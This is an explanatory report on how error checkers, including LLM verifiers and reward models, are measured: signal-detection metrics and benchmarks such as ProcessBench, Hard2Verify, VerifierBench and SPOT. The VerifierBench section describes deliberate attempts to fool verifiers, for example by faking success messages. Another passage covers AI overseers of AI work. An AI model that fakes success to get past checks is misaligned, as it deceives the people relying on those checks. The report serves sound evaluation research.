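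A score on seeded errors is therefore hard to interpret without some natural errors for comparison. Researchers can improve the seeding by recording which errors people or AI systems make, how often they make them and how easy they are to spot, and then planting errors in similar proportions. They can also test the checker on a small set of natural errors. If it catches 80% of the seeded errors but only 30% of the natural ones, the seeded score is a poor estimate of how well it would do on real work.

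### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and sensitivity

The catch rate is the share of wrong items that a checker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that it flags. A checker can get a perfect catch rate by flagging everything, so neither rate means much without the other.

In the study by Dong and colleagues, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and had a false-alarm rate of 10%. The researchers counted a score as flagged if an expert rated their agreement with it 1 or 2 out of 5.

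Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of correct items the checker accepts. For these experts, it is the average of 44% and 90%, or 67%. A checker that guesses, flags everything or flags nothing scores 50%.

Another way to combine the rates comes from signal detection theory, which treats each verdict as a comparison between evidence and a threshold. A checker sees some evidence that an item is wrong and flags the item if the evidence is strong enough. Wrong items produce more evidence on average, but the amounts overlap, so any threshold lets some errors through or flags some correct work. The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d prime") measures how far apart the two groups are:

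d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal distribution. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the experts, z(44%) is −0.15 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.13. A checker who can't tell wrong items from correct ones has a d′ of 0, and a d′ of 3 would be very good. A catch rate of 100% makes d′ infinite, so researchers usually adjust perfect scores slightly.

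The formula assumes that the evidence for both groups is normally distributed with the same spread. Dong and colleagues do not report d′, but they found that a planted error received a lower agreement rating than a correct AI score 77% of the time. If the formula's assumption holds, a d′ of 1.13 should give about 79%, so the assumption seems reasonable here.

The figures still depend on the choice of errors. The experts caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so larger errors would have given a higher d′. Screening out planted errors that required outside knowledge may also have made the test easier. All 12 experts accepted a natural error of this kind, in a video whose narrator places DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge the explanation. The AI judge caught the error.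 One person, who had read the AI's comments, set the ground truth, but the 77% figure held up when the researchers used the experts' unaided ratings instead.

### Separating sensitivity from strictness

Strictness is a checker's general tendency to reject. Two checkers can be equally good at telling wrong items from correct ones and still get different catch rates because one needs less evidence to reject. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula for the position of the threshold:

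c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The value of c is positive when a checker is reluctant to flag and negative when the checker flags readily. The experts' c is about 0.72, so they were fairly lenient, partly because the researchers counted only ratings of 1 and 2 as flags. Counting ratings of 3 as well would probably have raised both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

With d′ fixed at 1.13, a stricter group with a 30% false-alarm rate would catch 73% of the errors, while a more lenient group with a 2% false-alarm rate would catch 18%. Balanced accuracy would be 71% for the strict group and 58% for the lenient one, so this measure doesn't fully separate sensitivity from strictness.

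A checker with low sensitivity needs more knowledge, better tools or more time. If only its strictness is wrong, clearer instructions about when to reject may be enough. A training course that raises the catch rate from 44% to 73% may only have made people reject more work, in which case the false-alarm rate would rise too.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that oversee other AI systems' work. A long record of how the work was done might make errors harder to notice, which would lower sensitivity. Or it might give the overseer more to doubt, making it stricter and more likely to reject correct work. A simple accuracy score doesn't show which effect occurred, and the two require different remedies.

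The distinction between sensitivity and threshold is harder to apply when a change affects both. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three language models in 168,000 trials to see whether temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of their output, would act like a change in strictness. Raising it shifted the models' thresholds but also increased their sensitivity, because temperature changes the answers as well as the models' confidence in them.

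### When most of the work is correct

A checker's usefulness also depends on the base rate, the share of items that are wrong before checking. Suppose the experts check 1,000 items, of which 50 are wrong, at the rates from the EduPanel study. They catch 22 of the 50 wrong items (44%) and also flag 95 of the 950 correct ones (10%). In total, they flag 117 items, of which only 22 are wrong, and miss 28 errors.

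About one in five of the experts' flags is correct (22 of 117), so someone still has to separate the errors from the 95 false alarms. The check lowers the error rate modestly, from 5% of all items to 3.2% of the 883 that the experts pass.

The same experts' flags would be right more often in the study itself, about 59% of the time, because about a quarter of the items used to calculate the two rates were planted errors. Benchmarks often include many wrong items because this gives more information per hour of checking, but as a result the share of correct flags on a benchmark can't predict the share in real work. The catch rate and false-alarm rate carry over better if the errors are similar and the checker behaves the same way. People may behave differently when errors are rare, which a later section covers.

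Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is especially misleading when errors are rare. The table shows results for different levels of strictness on the same 1,000 items. The lenient, expert and strict checkers all have a d′ of 1.13.

| Checker | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Items flagged | Errors passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50 | 95% |
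| Lenient | 18% | 2% | 28 | 41 | 94% |
| Experts | 44% | 10% | 117 | 28 | 88% |
| Strict | 73% | 30% | 321 | 14 | 70% |

The checker who flags nothing has the highest accuracy but catches no errors, while the strict checker has the lowest accuracy and catches the most. The better choice depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If each false alarm costs $50 to investigate, the strict checker is well worth the extra work when a missed error costs $10,000, but flagging nothing is cheapest when a missed error costs $100.

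These measures assume that someone can tell whether a flag is right, which is harder when the checker writes a list of faults. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a program matched each reported fault to the planted errors by line number, keywords and error type. Naming the right line was enough to get credit, so a reviewer who did so for the wrong reason would still count as having caught the error. To measure whether a checker understands the fault, people have to read the explanations or score location and explanation separately.

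### Recording time and confidence

A catch rate is hard to interpret without the time spent checking. Aurigemma and Panko report that people can inspect only about 100 to 200 lines of code an hour and that their catch rate falls quickly if they go faster. Two checkers with the same d′ are not equally useful if one needs three minutes per item and the other needs thirty.

Checking time also shows how many hours go into each caught error. If the experts in the example spend six minutes per item, checking 1,000 items takes 100 hours, or about four and a half hours for each of the 22 errors they catch. Sorting the flagged items adds more time. Without these figures, a company can't tell whether to train its checkers, hire more of them or pay for better tools.

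A checker's stated confidence gives more information than a pass or fail. If checkers rate how likely each item is to be wrong, researchers can use a single test to calculate the catch rate and false-alarm rate at every possible threshold for flagging an item. A manager can also send the uncertain items to a second checker and accept the first checker's judgment on the rest.

This only works if the confidence is informative. Calibration is the usual test, but it isn't sufficient. A checker is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the items it rates as 80% likely to be wrong are wrong. If 5% of all items are wrong, a checker that gives every item a 5% chance of being wrong is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which items are wrong. Cacioli similarly points out that common calibration scores for language models mix the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with a general tendency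 to sound confident or cautious. Researchers therefore need to report sensitivity alongside calibration.

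## Benchmarks for checking mathematics and code

Mathematics and code have some of the most developed benchmarks for machine verifiers, partly because experts can often agree on whether a step follows or a program works. Three mathematics benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 test how well verifiers check individual steps. In a benchmark from October 2026, AI agents write programs that check other agents' work.

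The meaning of "positive" varies between papers. Most papers use it for correct work, so their "true positive rate" is the share of correct work that the verifier accepts, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus that share. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses it for a proof that contains an error, so its "recall" is a catch rate. The figures below are catch rates and false-alarm rates unless the text names another score.

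### Finding the first wrong step

One item in the ProcessBench benchmark is a small language model's attempt to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The first two steps correctly reduce 568° to 208°. The third wrongly equates cos θ with cos(180° − θ), which has the opposite sign. The verifier has to identify the third step as the error. If a solution has no errors, the verifier has to report that.

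*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote for problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. The task is to find only the first error in a solution, because later steps are hard to classify. For example, if one step wrongly concludes that x = 2, the algebra after it may be valid and still give wrong values.

Three people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics checked each solution in ProcessBench, using a reference solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three people gave the same answer. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three of the five agreed. Discarding them makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes work that people find hard to check, so verifiers may score higher on ProcessBench than they would on unfiltered work.

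The labels also show that a correct final answer can be weak evidence of correct reasoning. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% of those to school arithmetic problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those in the hardest set.

The main score is the harmonic mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct solutions accepted. An error counts as caught only if the verifier names the right step. The harmonic mean is low if either share is low. One model caught 7.7% of the errors in the arithmetic set and raised no false alarms, which gives it a harmonic mean of 14%. Its balanced accuracy, the simple average of the two shares, would be 54%.

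OpenAI's o1-mini did best, with an average score of 87.9. On the hardest set it caught 75% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 8%, while GPT-4o caught 45% with a false-alarm rate of 34%. Process reward models, which developers train specifically to score each step, did worse than the best general models. Zheng and colleagues suggest one reason is that developers had often labelled a training step as good if it tended to lead to the right final answer, even though many wrong steps also tend to lead to right answers.

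Strong verifiers are now hard to tell apart on ProcessBench, at least on its easier problems. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a verifier that converts reasoning into a form a program can check, and reports a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 11% on the arithmetic set. In 2024, o1-mini had already caught 89% with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Its catches counted only if it identified the right step, whereas the newer figure appears to count any rejection.

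### Errors written to order

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows which kinds of error a verifier misses, which ProcessBench doesn't. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite solutions that were correct throughout to include a chosen fault, such as a circular argument, a missing condition or a step that contradicts an earlier one. The benchmark has 6,216 items with labels for 83,456 steps. Besides eight categories of fault, it has a small ninth category of different correct solutions to the same problem, which tests whether a verifier accepts an unfamiliar method.

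Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. Up to 8% of the changes may be unsound, so a small difference between two verifiers' scores is limited evidence that one is better.

The score, called PRMScore, is a weighted combination of separate scores for correct and wrong steps. People scored 83.8, the best models 68.8 and random guessing 50. One of the best models, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0, caught 50% of the wrong steps with a false-alarm rate of 11%. GPT-4o caught 58% but scored slightly lower, at 66.8, because its false-alarm rate was 17%. Both have a d′ of about 1.2, which means they distinguish correct steps from wrong ones about equally well, but GPT-4o flags steps as wrong more readily.

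In 758 items, the planted fault is a redundant step, which doesn't make the solution wrong. Open process reward models averaged about 50 in this category, no better than guessing, while people scored 80. Part of the gap between people and models therefore comes from counting redundancy as a fault, since a verifier checking only whether a proof is correct is right to accept a needless but valid step.

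### Labelling every step of frontier models' proofs

By late 2025 the solutions in both benchmarks looked easy compared with the work that people needed to check. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses proofs by three of the strongest models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which attempted 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. It contains 200 of their solutions, and 78.5% of these answer open-ended questions, so a verifier usually can't just compare a final answer with one it remembers.

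A team of 52 annotators labelled all 1,860 steps. On average, each solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 to review, or about 16 minutes per step in total. The annotators had official solutions and could use software, including language models, as an aid. They marked a step as wrong if it contained an error, used a theorem without meeting its conditions or depended on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 780 steps were wrong. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

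Verifiers judge each step, decide whether the whole solution is correct, and identify the first error. Each table cell gives the catch rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

| Verifier | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% / 6% | 94% / 14% | 63% / 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% / 12% | 91% / 19% | 53% / 48% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% / 5% | 80% / 12% | 49% / 21% |
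| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 3% | 59% / 2% | 26% / 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% / 2% | 16% / 2% | 1% / 2% |

Catch rates are highest when a verifier judges the solution as a whole, because an objection to any step counts, even if the real error is elsewhere. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed solutions but identified the first error in only 63% of them. Someone who wants to repair a proof needs to know where the error is.

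Weak verifiers fail mainly by accepting almost everything. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on the matching task in Hard2Verify, where it found the first error in about 1% of flawed solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on the Hard2Verify task. One proof made a general claim but established it for only one input. The annotators rejected the step, but a fairly strong open model accepted it without mentioning the gap.

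The wording of the question also affects scores. When Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled every step and the researchers took the first one it rejected as its answer, its score for finding the first error rose from 52.5 to 62.8. The same change lowered another model's score from 45.2 to 33.6.

In 2026, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* still used Hard2Verify to measure how often a verifier finds every error in a proof, which is harder than finding one. By that measure, its method only matched the baseline on Hard2Verify but beat it on ArxivMathGradingBench, a benchmark that uses papers.

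### More computation and self-checking

Verifiers did better when they reasoned for longer. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its score for judging steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. GPT-5 improved by about 12% in relative terms.

The researchers had gpt-oss-20B check each solution many times at low effort, then took a majority vote among 4 to 16 of its verdicts. The vote was hardly better than a single check. They suggest that each step needs careful thought, which several rushed checks can't replace. A majority vote also can't catch an error that most of the checks miss.

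Later results fit that explanation. In a 2026 test on the same benchmark, taking the majority verdict of eight checks cut the false-alarm rate of the small model Qwen3-8B from 21% to 8%, but raised its catch rate only from 18.0% to 18.8%. Voting seems to filter out occasional objections to correct work, but it doesn't help when most of the checks miss the same error. On the easier ProcessBench problems, voting among four checks raised the same model's catch rate more, by three to five percentage points.

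The evidence on models checking their own work is less clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly rejected 7% of its own correct steps but 15% of GPT-5's, which looks like a preference for its own style of argument. It also caught a smaller share of errors in its own proofs than in the other models' proofs. But GPT-5 also had its lowest catch rate on Gemini's proofs, so those errors may be hard to spot. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest to catch for all three models, including Claude itself.

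Pandit and colleagues also report that models judged their own steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps, and they take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. The comparison sets a low bar, because a model that wrote 60% of its steps correctly and accepted all of them would agree with the human labels 60% of the time. To beat its solving rate, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

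### Verifiers that are too lenient or too strict

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) examines why verifiers lean towards accepting or rejecting work. In one example, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and Qwen3-8B repeated the error and approved the solution. In another, the model rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area because of a quibble about the diagram's side labels.

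Telling a verifier to be more critical can raise its false-alarm rate more than its catch rate. On Hard2Verify, such a prompt raised Qwen3-8B's catch rate from 13% to 18% and its false-alarm rate from 6% to 21%.

The researchers then adjusted the model's strictness by changing its internal activations. They collected wrong steps that the model accepted in some runs and rejected in others. For each run, they recorded the activations at the paragraph break just before the model discussed the step. They used the average difference between the rejecting and accepting runs as a direction, and adding it to the activations in later checks made the model stricter. They found a direction for leniency in the same way, using correct steps.

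With the strict direction at its best setting, the model marked 33% fewer flawed solutions as fully correct on one part of ProcessBench. With the lenient direction, it rejected 57% fewer correct solutions. Both changes take effect before the model writes about the step, so the written check may sometimes justify a verdict that the model was already likely to give. Readers therefore can't assume that a convincing explanation produced the verdict.

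Making every check stricter reduces misses but increases false alarms. To reduce both, Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the activations whether a solution is correct. The system makes the verifier stricter on solutions the classifier predicts are wrong and more lenient on those it predicts are right. With FARE-20B, an open model already trained as an evaluator, the catch rate for the first error on Hard2Verify rose from 29% to 37%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 24% to 19%. Changing strictness alone can't improve both rates, so the verifier must also have become better at distinguishing errors from correct work.

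It still failed to locate most first errors. The study covers open models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the strongest models of 2026 have the same problem or would improve with the same treatment.

### Agents that write verifiers

Language models tend to accept too many flawed proofs when they judge hard ones, but they tend to reject too much correct work when they write programs to do the judging. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. The work to check is a set of calls to software tools in 95 tasks, a change to an environment, such as a shop's order records, in 80, and a repair to a program in 47.

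The agent receives the same instructions and environment as an agent that has to do the task. It writes an executable verifier, which it can test on its own examples. The researchers then run the finished verifier on hidden cases, 4,993 in total. Of these, 1,566 are valid solutions, including many that reach the goal in unusual ways. The other 3,427 are invalid and include 798 deliberate attempts to fool the verifier, for example by faking a success message.

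The main score is normalised balanced accuracy, which equals the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate in percentage points. A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. The 19 models scored between 10.6 and 62.1. The table shows some of them, and its false-alarm rates also count valid solutions on which the verifier crashed or gave no verdict.

| Model | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Score |
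|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.6% | 32.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.3% | 32.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.2% | 29.8% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.0% | 43.2% | 52.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.5% | 68.3% | 14.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 89.5% | 78.9% | 10.6 |

Even the weakest model caught about nine in ten invalid solutions. The models differed much more in how many valid solutions they rejected. On average, their verifiers failed to accept 21% of valid solutions in the tool-call tasks, 60% in the code tasks and 72% in the tasks that change an environment.

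The scores also depend on the harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 54.0 to 66.2, the highest in the study, when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code instead of the common harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex. The harnesses used different reasoning settings, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the harness.

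### Why the verifiers reject good work

An agent that does a task needs only one valid solution, but a verifier has to accept all of them. A verifier usually passes work only if it meets every condition in its program, so one unnecessary condition can rule out every valid solution. Invalid work may fail the same condition, and the rejection then counts as correct even though the reason for it is wrong.

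In one task, an agent had to submit a credit card application and record why a customer was closing an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier with a list of permitted tools, but the list left out a harmless query that looks up a customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the verifier rejected them. In another task, a verifier identified office items by keyword, but its keyword list left out headphones. It therefore counted two office items instead of three and rejected every valid solution.

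Most false rejections come from verifiers that reject everything. In earlier records for nine models, such verifiers produced 88% to 96% of the false rejections. In separate runs with GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected every case. These failures also inflate the catch rate and can make a low acceptance rate for attacks misleading. On tasks that change an environment, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted no attacks, but they accepted only 23% of the valid solutions.

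Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty verifiers to see why the agents' own tests had not exposed the faults. In eight cases, the agent tested only solutions that its mistaken condition allowed. If an agent wrongly assumes that a repair can't change files in a certain folder, it is unlikely to test one that does. Testing invalid solutions doesn't reveal the fault either, because the verifier is supposed to reject them.

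In the other eight cases, the agent never saw its verifier accept a complete solution. It submitted the verifier anyway and acknowledged the gap in its final message. Agents could run code in the environment only 20 times per task, and many used all 20 runs. The researchers chose these 16 verifiers to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is.

More reasoning did little to help here, unlike in Hard2Verify. Raising GPT-6 Astra's effort from low to high changed its score by +0.5 points in one harness and −1.3 in another. In the common harness, it used up its allowance on 77 of 127 tasks at high effort, compared with 4 at low effort. Yin and colleagues suggest having agents trace each condition back to the instructions and test solutions that vary whatever the instructions leave open, but they have not measured whether this works.

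### Established tests that reject correct code

Human-written tests can have the same fault. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that AI companies have long used to compare their models. A model proposes a repair, which is checked with tests based on the original programmers' repair. A test might call a function by a name that isn't in the problem description, so a model that fixes the problem but chooses another name would fail.

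In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved all 500 correctly could still fail all 82. The 59.4% figure can't be extended to the problems OpenAI left out, because faulty tests are one reason models often fail a problem. In 2026 OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and again found tests that rejected correct solutions.

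Benchmarks can also accept bad work. While preparing VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues removed 45 of their original 267 tasks because of faults in the source benchmarks. They dropped all 37 tasks they had taken from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because its software counted skipped tests as passes. They also dropped three SWE-bench tasks in which a repair that changed nothing could pass, and five other tasks in which the answer key conflicted with the stated rules about which details an agent could leave out.

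To find such faults, the researchers removed or weakened individual checks in each source verifier and confirmed that the verdict changed on at least one test case. They also ran verifiers that always accept, always reject, or accept only the reference solution, all of which a good set of test cases should expose. A set that passes these tests may still contain wrong labels, because a case and the source verifier may be based on the same misreading of the task.

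### What a good score supports

To the extent that a benchmark's labels are reliable, a high score is evidence that a verifier can tell right from wrong on similar work at the strictness tested. Even then, the margin of error can be wide. The whole-solution rates in Hard2Verify imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were fully correct, so GPT-5's false-alarm rate of 14% is based on six mistaken rejections. The true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 28%, which would mean about 65 to 265 false alarms among 950 correct proofs.

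A verifier that is good at finding errors may not be good at other tasks. Song and colleagues had seven process reward models choose the best of eight answers to a problem, and found almost no relation between how well the models chose and their PRMScores on PRMBench. One model with a PRMScore of 47.0, which is below chance, chose slightly better than a model that scored 65.5. The seven models chose almost equally well, so the test could not have shown much of a relation, but the results don't support using one score to predict the other.

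Leaked test items weaken the evidence further. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had been trained on some SWE-bench Verified problems. Leaks and faulty tests make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet a requirement missing from the problem description. It then outscores a model that solved the problem independently.

A verifier can benefit from leaks too. If its training data included the official solution, it can spot where a proof differs from that solution without checking the reasoning, and it may then reject a valid proof that takes another approach. Pandit and colleagues reduced this risk by using recent problems that mostly ask for proofs, but they also published their labelled data, so the training data of models trained since October 2025 may include the labels. Researchers can test for this by comparing a verifier's results on the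 published items with its results on similarly difficult problems written after its training ended.

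## Benchmarks for checking research and professional work

No program can decide whether an experiment supports its conclusion or whether a legal memo gives good advice, so benchmarks for this kind of work have to take their ground truth from people. People disagree, however. For *SteuerLLM* (2026), which tests language models on German tax law, three evaluators with a background in the subject independently graded 20 statements, and all three gave the same grade to only 3 of them.

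Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by using errors that authors have admitted or by inserting a flaw into sound work. Otherwise they have to rely on experts' verdicts and measure how much the experts disagree.

### Research plans that differ by one flaw

Experts can more easily agree on which of two nearly identical research plans is better than on whether a single plan is good. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a benchmark of 1,858 pairs of plans. One plan in each pair describes an experiment from a published machine-learning paper, and the other is the same plan with a small edit that introduces a methodological flaw. The median plan is about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changes 2% of the text.

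To make a pair, a language model extracts the facts of an experiment from the paper and writes them up as a plan. It then chooses a flaw and edits a copy of the plan to include it. Language models also check that the original plan is faithful to the paper, that the edit would change the experiment, and that a reader could detect the flaw without seeing the paper. The original plan may have weaknesses, as long as the edited one is worse.

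The benchmark has eight kinds of flaw. The table describes six of them, with invented examples.

| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | A second factor changes along with the one being tested | The new method also gets more training data |
| Blocked mechanism | The set-up removes the situation in which the method would help | Researchers test a memory aid on texts too short to need one |
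| Measurement mismatch | The measure does not fit the claim | A claim about honesty rests on a score for politeness |
| Unfair comparison | One method gets an advantage | Researchers tune only the new method |
| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | A theorem's conditions no longer hold | A guarantee for independent samples supports a claim about repeated ones |
| Data leakage | A method uses information it should not have | Test questions appear in the training data |

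### A worked pair

The instructions for the people who validated the benchmark include a simple pair of plans for practice. Only Plan B tunes a model's settings directly on the test set, the data reserved for measuring final accuracy. The pair also contains the phrase "Following established best practices", which sounds rigorous without changing either plan.

Suppose the researchers try 20 settings, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on a test set of 500 questions. Chance typically moves each measured accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points (one standard deviation). If the 20 results vary independently, the best will be about 3.3 points too high on average, so researchers using Plan B will report about 83%. Under Plan A, if they choose a setting using separate data and then run the test once, they will report 80% on average.

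An equally good rival method that is tested once would therefore seem three points worse than the method in Plan B. The real inflation would probably be smaller, because all the settings are tested on the same questions and their results tend to be correlated.

For example, the flawed plan in a pair might restrict a rival method to very few parameters and claim that this makes the comparison fair. To choose correctly, a checker has to notice this difference between the plans, work out how it affects the result and ignore the claim of fairness. Many pairs in the benchmark are harder than this, because the researchers removed those that a panel of models had solved easily.

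### Swapping the order

Each model sees every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and gets credit only if it picks the original both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered in both orders, but 73.5% if its refusals count as errors.

The order of the two plans made a large difference to some models. Counting each order separately, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original about 66% of the time, but it chose the original in both orders for only 43% of the pairs. Reversing the order changed its choice in 871 pairs, compared with 261 for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6 also wrote the flawed plans and ran most of the automatic checks, so the benchmark may contain unusually many flaws that it tends to miss.

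When a model was right in only one of the two orders, the original plan had usually come first. A model that simply preferred the first plan would show the same pattern, so Ebadian and colleagues examined the reasoning behind these correct answers. Across 19 models, about 85% of the explanations identified the planted flaw and why it mattered. The models therefore often recognised a flaw in one order and accepted it in the other. One model called a plan's exclusion of certain failures a red flag, then praised the same exclusion when the order changed. The researchers suspect that reading the flawed plan first affects how models judge the original, but they have no clear explanation.

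The models also tended to treat detail as a sign of rigour and common practice as proof of validity, or to repeat the flawed plan's own justification. On a harder subset of 896 pairs, they were more accurate when told that one plan contained a flaw, and more accurate still when told what kind of flaw it was. The hint can't cause a false alarm here, because one plan in every pair is flawed. In ordinary review, where a plan may have no flaw, the same hint might only make a model stricter.

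### Why the figures may be optimistic

Ebadian and colleagues regard their accuracy figures as optimistic because each pair has one planted flaw and the checker can see the sound version beside it. A real proposal may have several weaknesses that interact, and usually comes without a better version for comparison. Some design choices can only be settled by running both experiments.

To test the effect of removing the comparison, the researchers had models score each plan alone from 0 to 100 and counted a pair as correct if the original had the higher average score. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, every model's accuracy was 4 to 19 percentage points lower than when it chose between the two plans in a single order. Opus 5 was still the most accurate, at 68.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

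Other features of the benchmark make the models look worse. It leaves out easy pairs, and some of its labels are doubtful. Reviewers with graduate-level training in machine learning examined 210 items. Based on their verdicts, the researchers estimate that 86% of the benchmark's pairs are valid. In most disputed items, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it clearly made the experiment worse. A judge that answered every valid pair correctly and chose the original in half of the remaining 14% would score 93%, so Opus 5 may be closer to the maximum than its score suggests.

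The benchmark does not show whether people would do better than models. Before learning which plan had the planted flaw, the reviewers chose the original in 59% of the items and the flawed plan in 35%, and were undecided in the rest. These figures are not comparable with the models' scores because the sample was weighted towards items that strong models had failed, the screen highlighted the differences between the plans, and reviewers could answer "unclear". A fair test would give people and models the same pairs, information and answer options.

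### Finding errors in whole papers

A reviewer of a full paper has to find an error as well as judge it. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built the SPOT benchmark in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* from errors that authors had acknowledged. They drew on withdrawn preprints and comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers. From more than 27,000 reports that pointed to a specific place in a paper, they kept 83 papers with 91 errors. All the papers date from 2024 or later, and a reader can detect each error from the paper alone. Equations or proofs contain 37 of the errors, and another 27 are duplicated figures.

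A model receives the paper's text and images and lists every error it finds, with its location. The main scores are recall, the share of known errors the model catches, and precision, the share of its flags that match a known error. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 10.1% recall and 3.1% precision. These models date from early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

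Repeated attempts found different errors, so o3 found an average of 18% of the errors in a single attempt but 38% at least once in four attempts, though every attempt also adds false positives. Within four attempts, o3 found most of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. The weaker GPT-4.1 found 44% of the duplicated figures.

For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into papers accepted for a 2025 machine-learning conference, instead of collecting existing errors. A language model listed each paper's main claims and rewrote one or more passages to undermine one of those claims. The same model then looked for the error, and the researchers discarded the errors it found. After this and other filters, the benchmark had 713 altered versions of papers, each with one inserted error. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 448 of the errors and GPT-5 wrote the other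 265. Both models started from the same 623 papers, so some papers appear twice, with one error from each model.

The models could return up to ten suspect passages per paper, ranked by importance. GPT-5 was the best model. Its first passage matched the error in 9.0% of cases, at least one of its first three matched in 19.2%, and at least one of all its passages matched in 39.1%. It usually returned nine passages, so a reader would have to examine about 22 passages for each error found.

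Both benchmarks have the usual weaknesses of admitted and planted errors. In Xi and colleagues' benchmark, the difficulty of the errors also depends partly on the model used for filtering. Three annotators checked samples of the inserted errors and judged 90% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 97% of those written by GPT-5 to be valid.

*SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests models on research proposals, shows that results on obvious planted errors can be misleading. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of 100 sound proposals, but only 1% of them after the researchers inserted severe flaws. Models were still too uncritical of the subtler flaws that occurred naturally in weak proposals.

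### The work created by false flags

One of o3's false flags in SPOT was a supposed contradiction in a chemistry paper, which gave the best concentration of an acid as 0.006 to 0.016 moles per litre but used 0.2 moles per litre in its experiments. The first figure was the concentration in the final mixture, and the second was the concentration of the acid before the chemists added it. A reviewer would have to trace the calculation before dismissing the flag.

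At a precision of 6.1%, a reviewer has to follow up about 16 flags to find one known error. If each flag takes 20 minutes, finding one error takes about five and a half hours. o3's scores imply roughly 315 flags across the whole benchmark. At that rate, checking them all would take about 105 hours and would find 19 errors but miss 72.

Every paper in SPOT has a known error, which makes the precision higher than it would be in ordinary use. If only one paper in ten had such an error, and o3 raised as many flags on the sound papers, the reviewer would spend about 55 hours checking about 164 flags for each error found.

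The true precision could be somewhat higher, because SPOT counts every flag that doesn't match a known error as false. Experts examined the flags on two papers and found one that correctly identified an error, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. Two papers are too few to estimate how often this happens.

Ranking the flags can save some work. In Xi and colleagues' test, a reader who stops after GPT-5's first three passages examines about 16 passages per error found, instead of 22, but finds only half as many errors.

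### Graders of professional work

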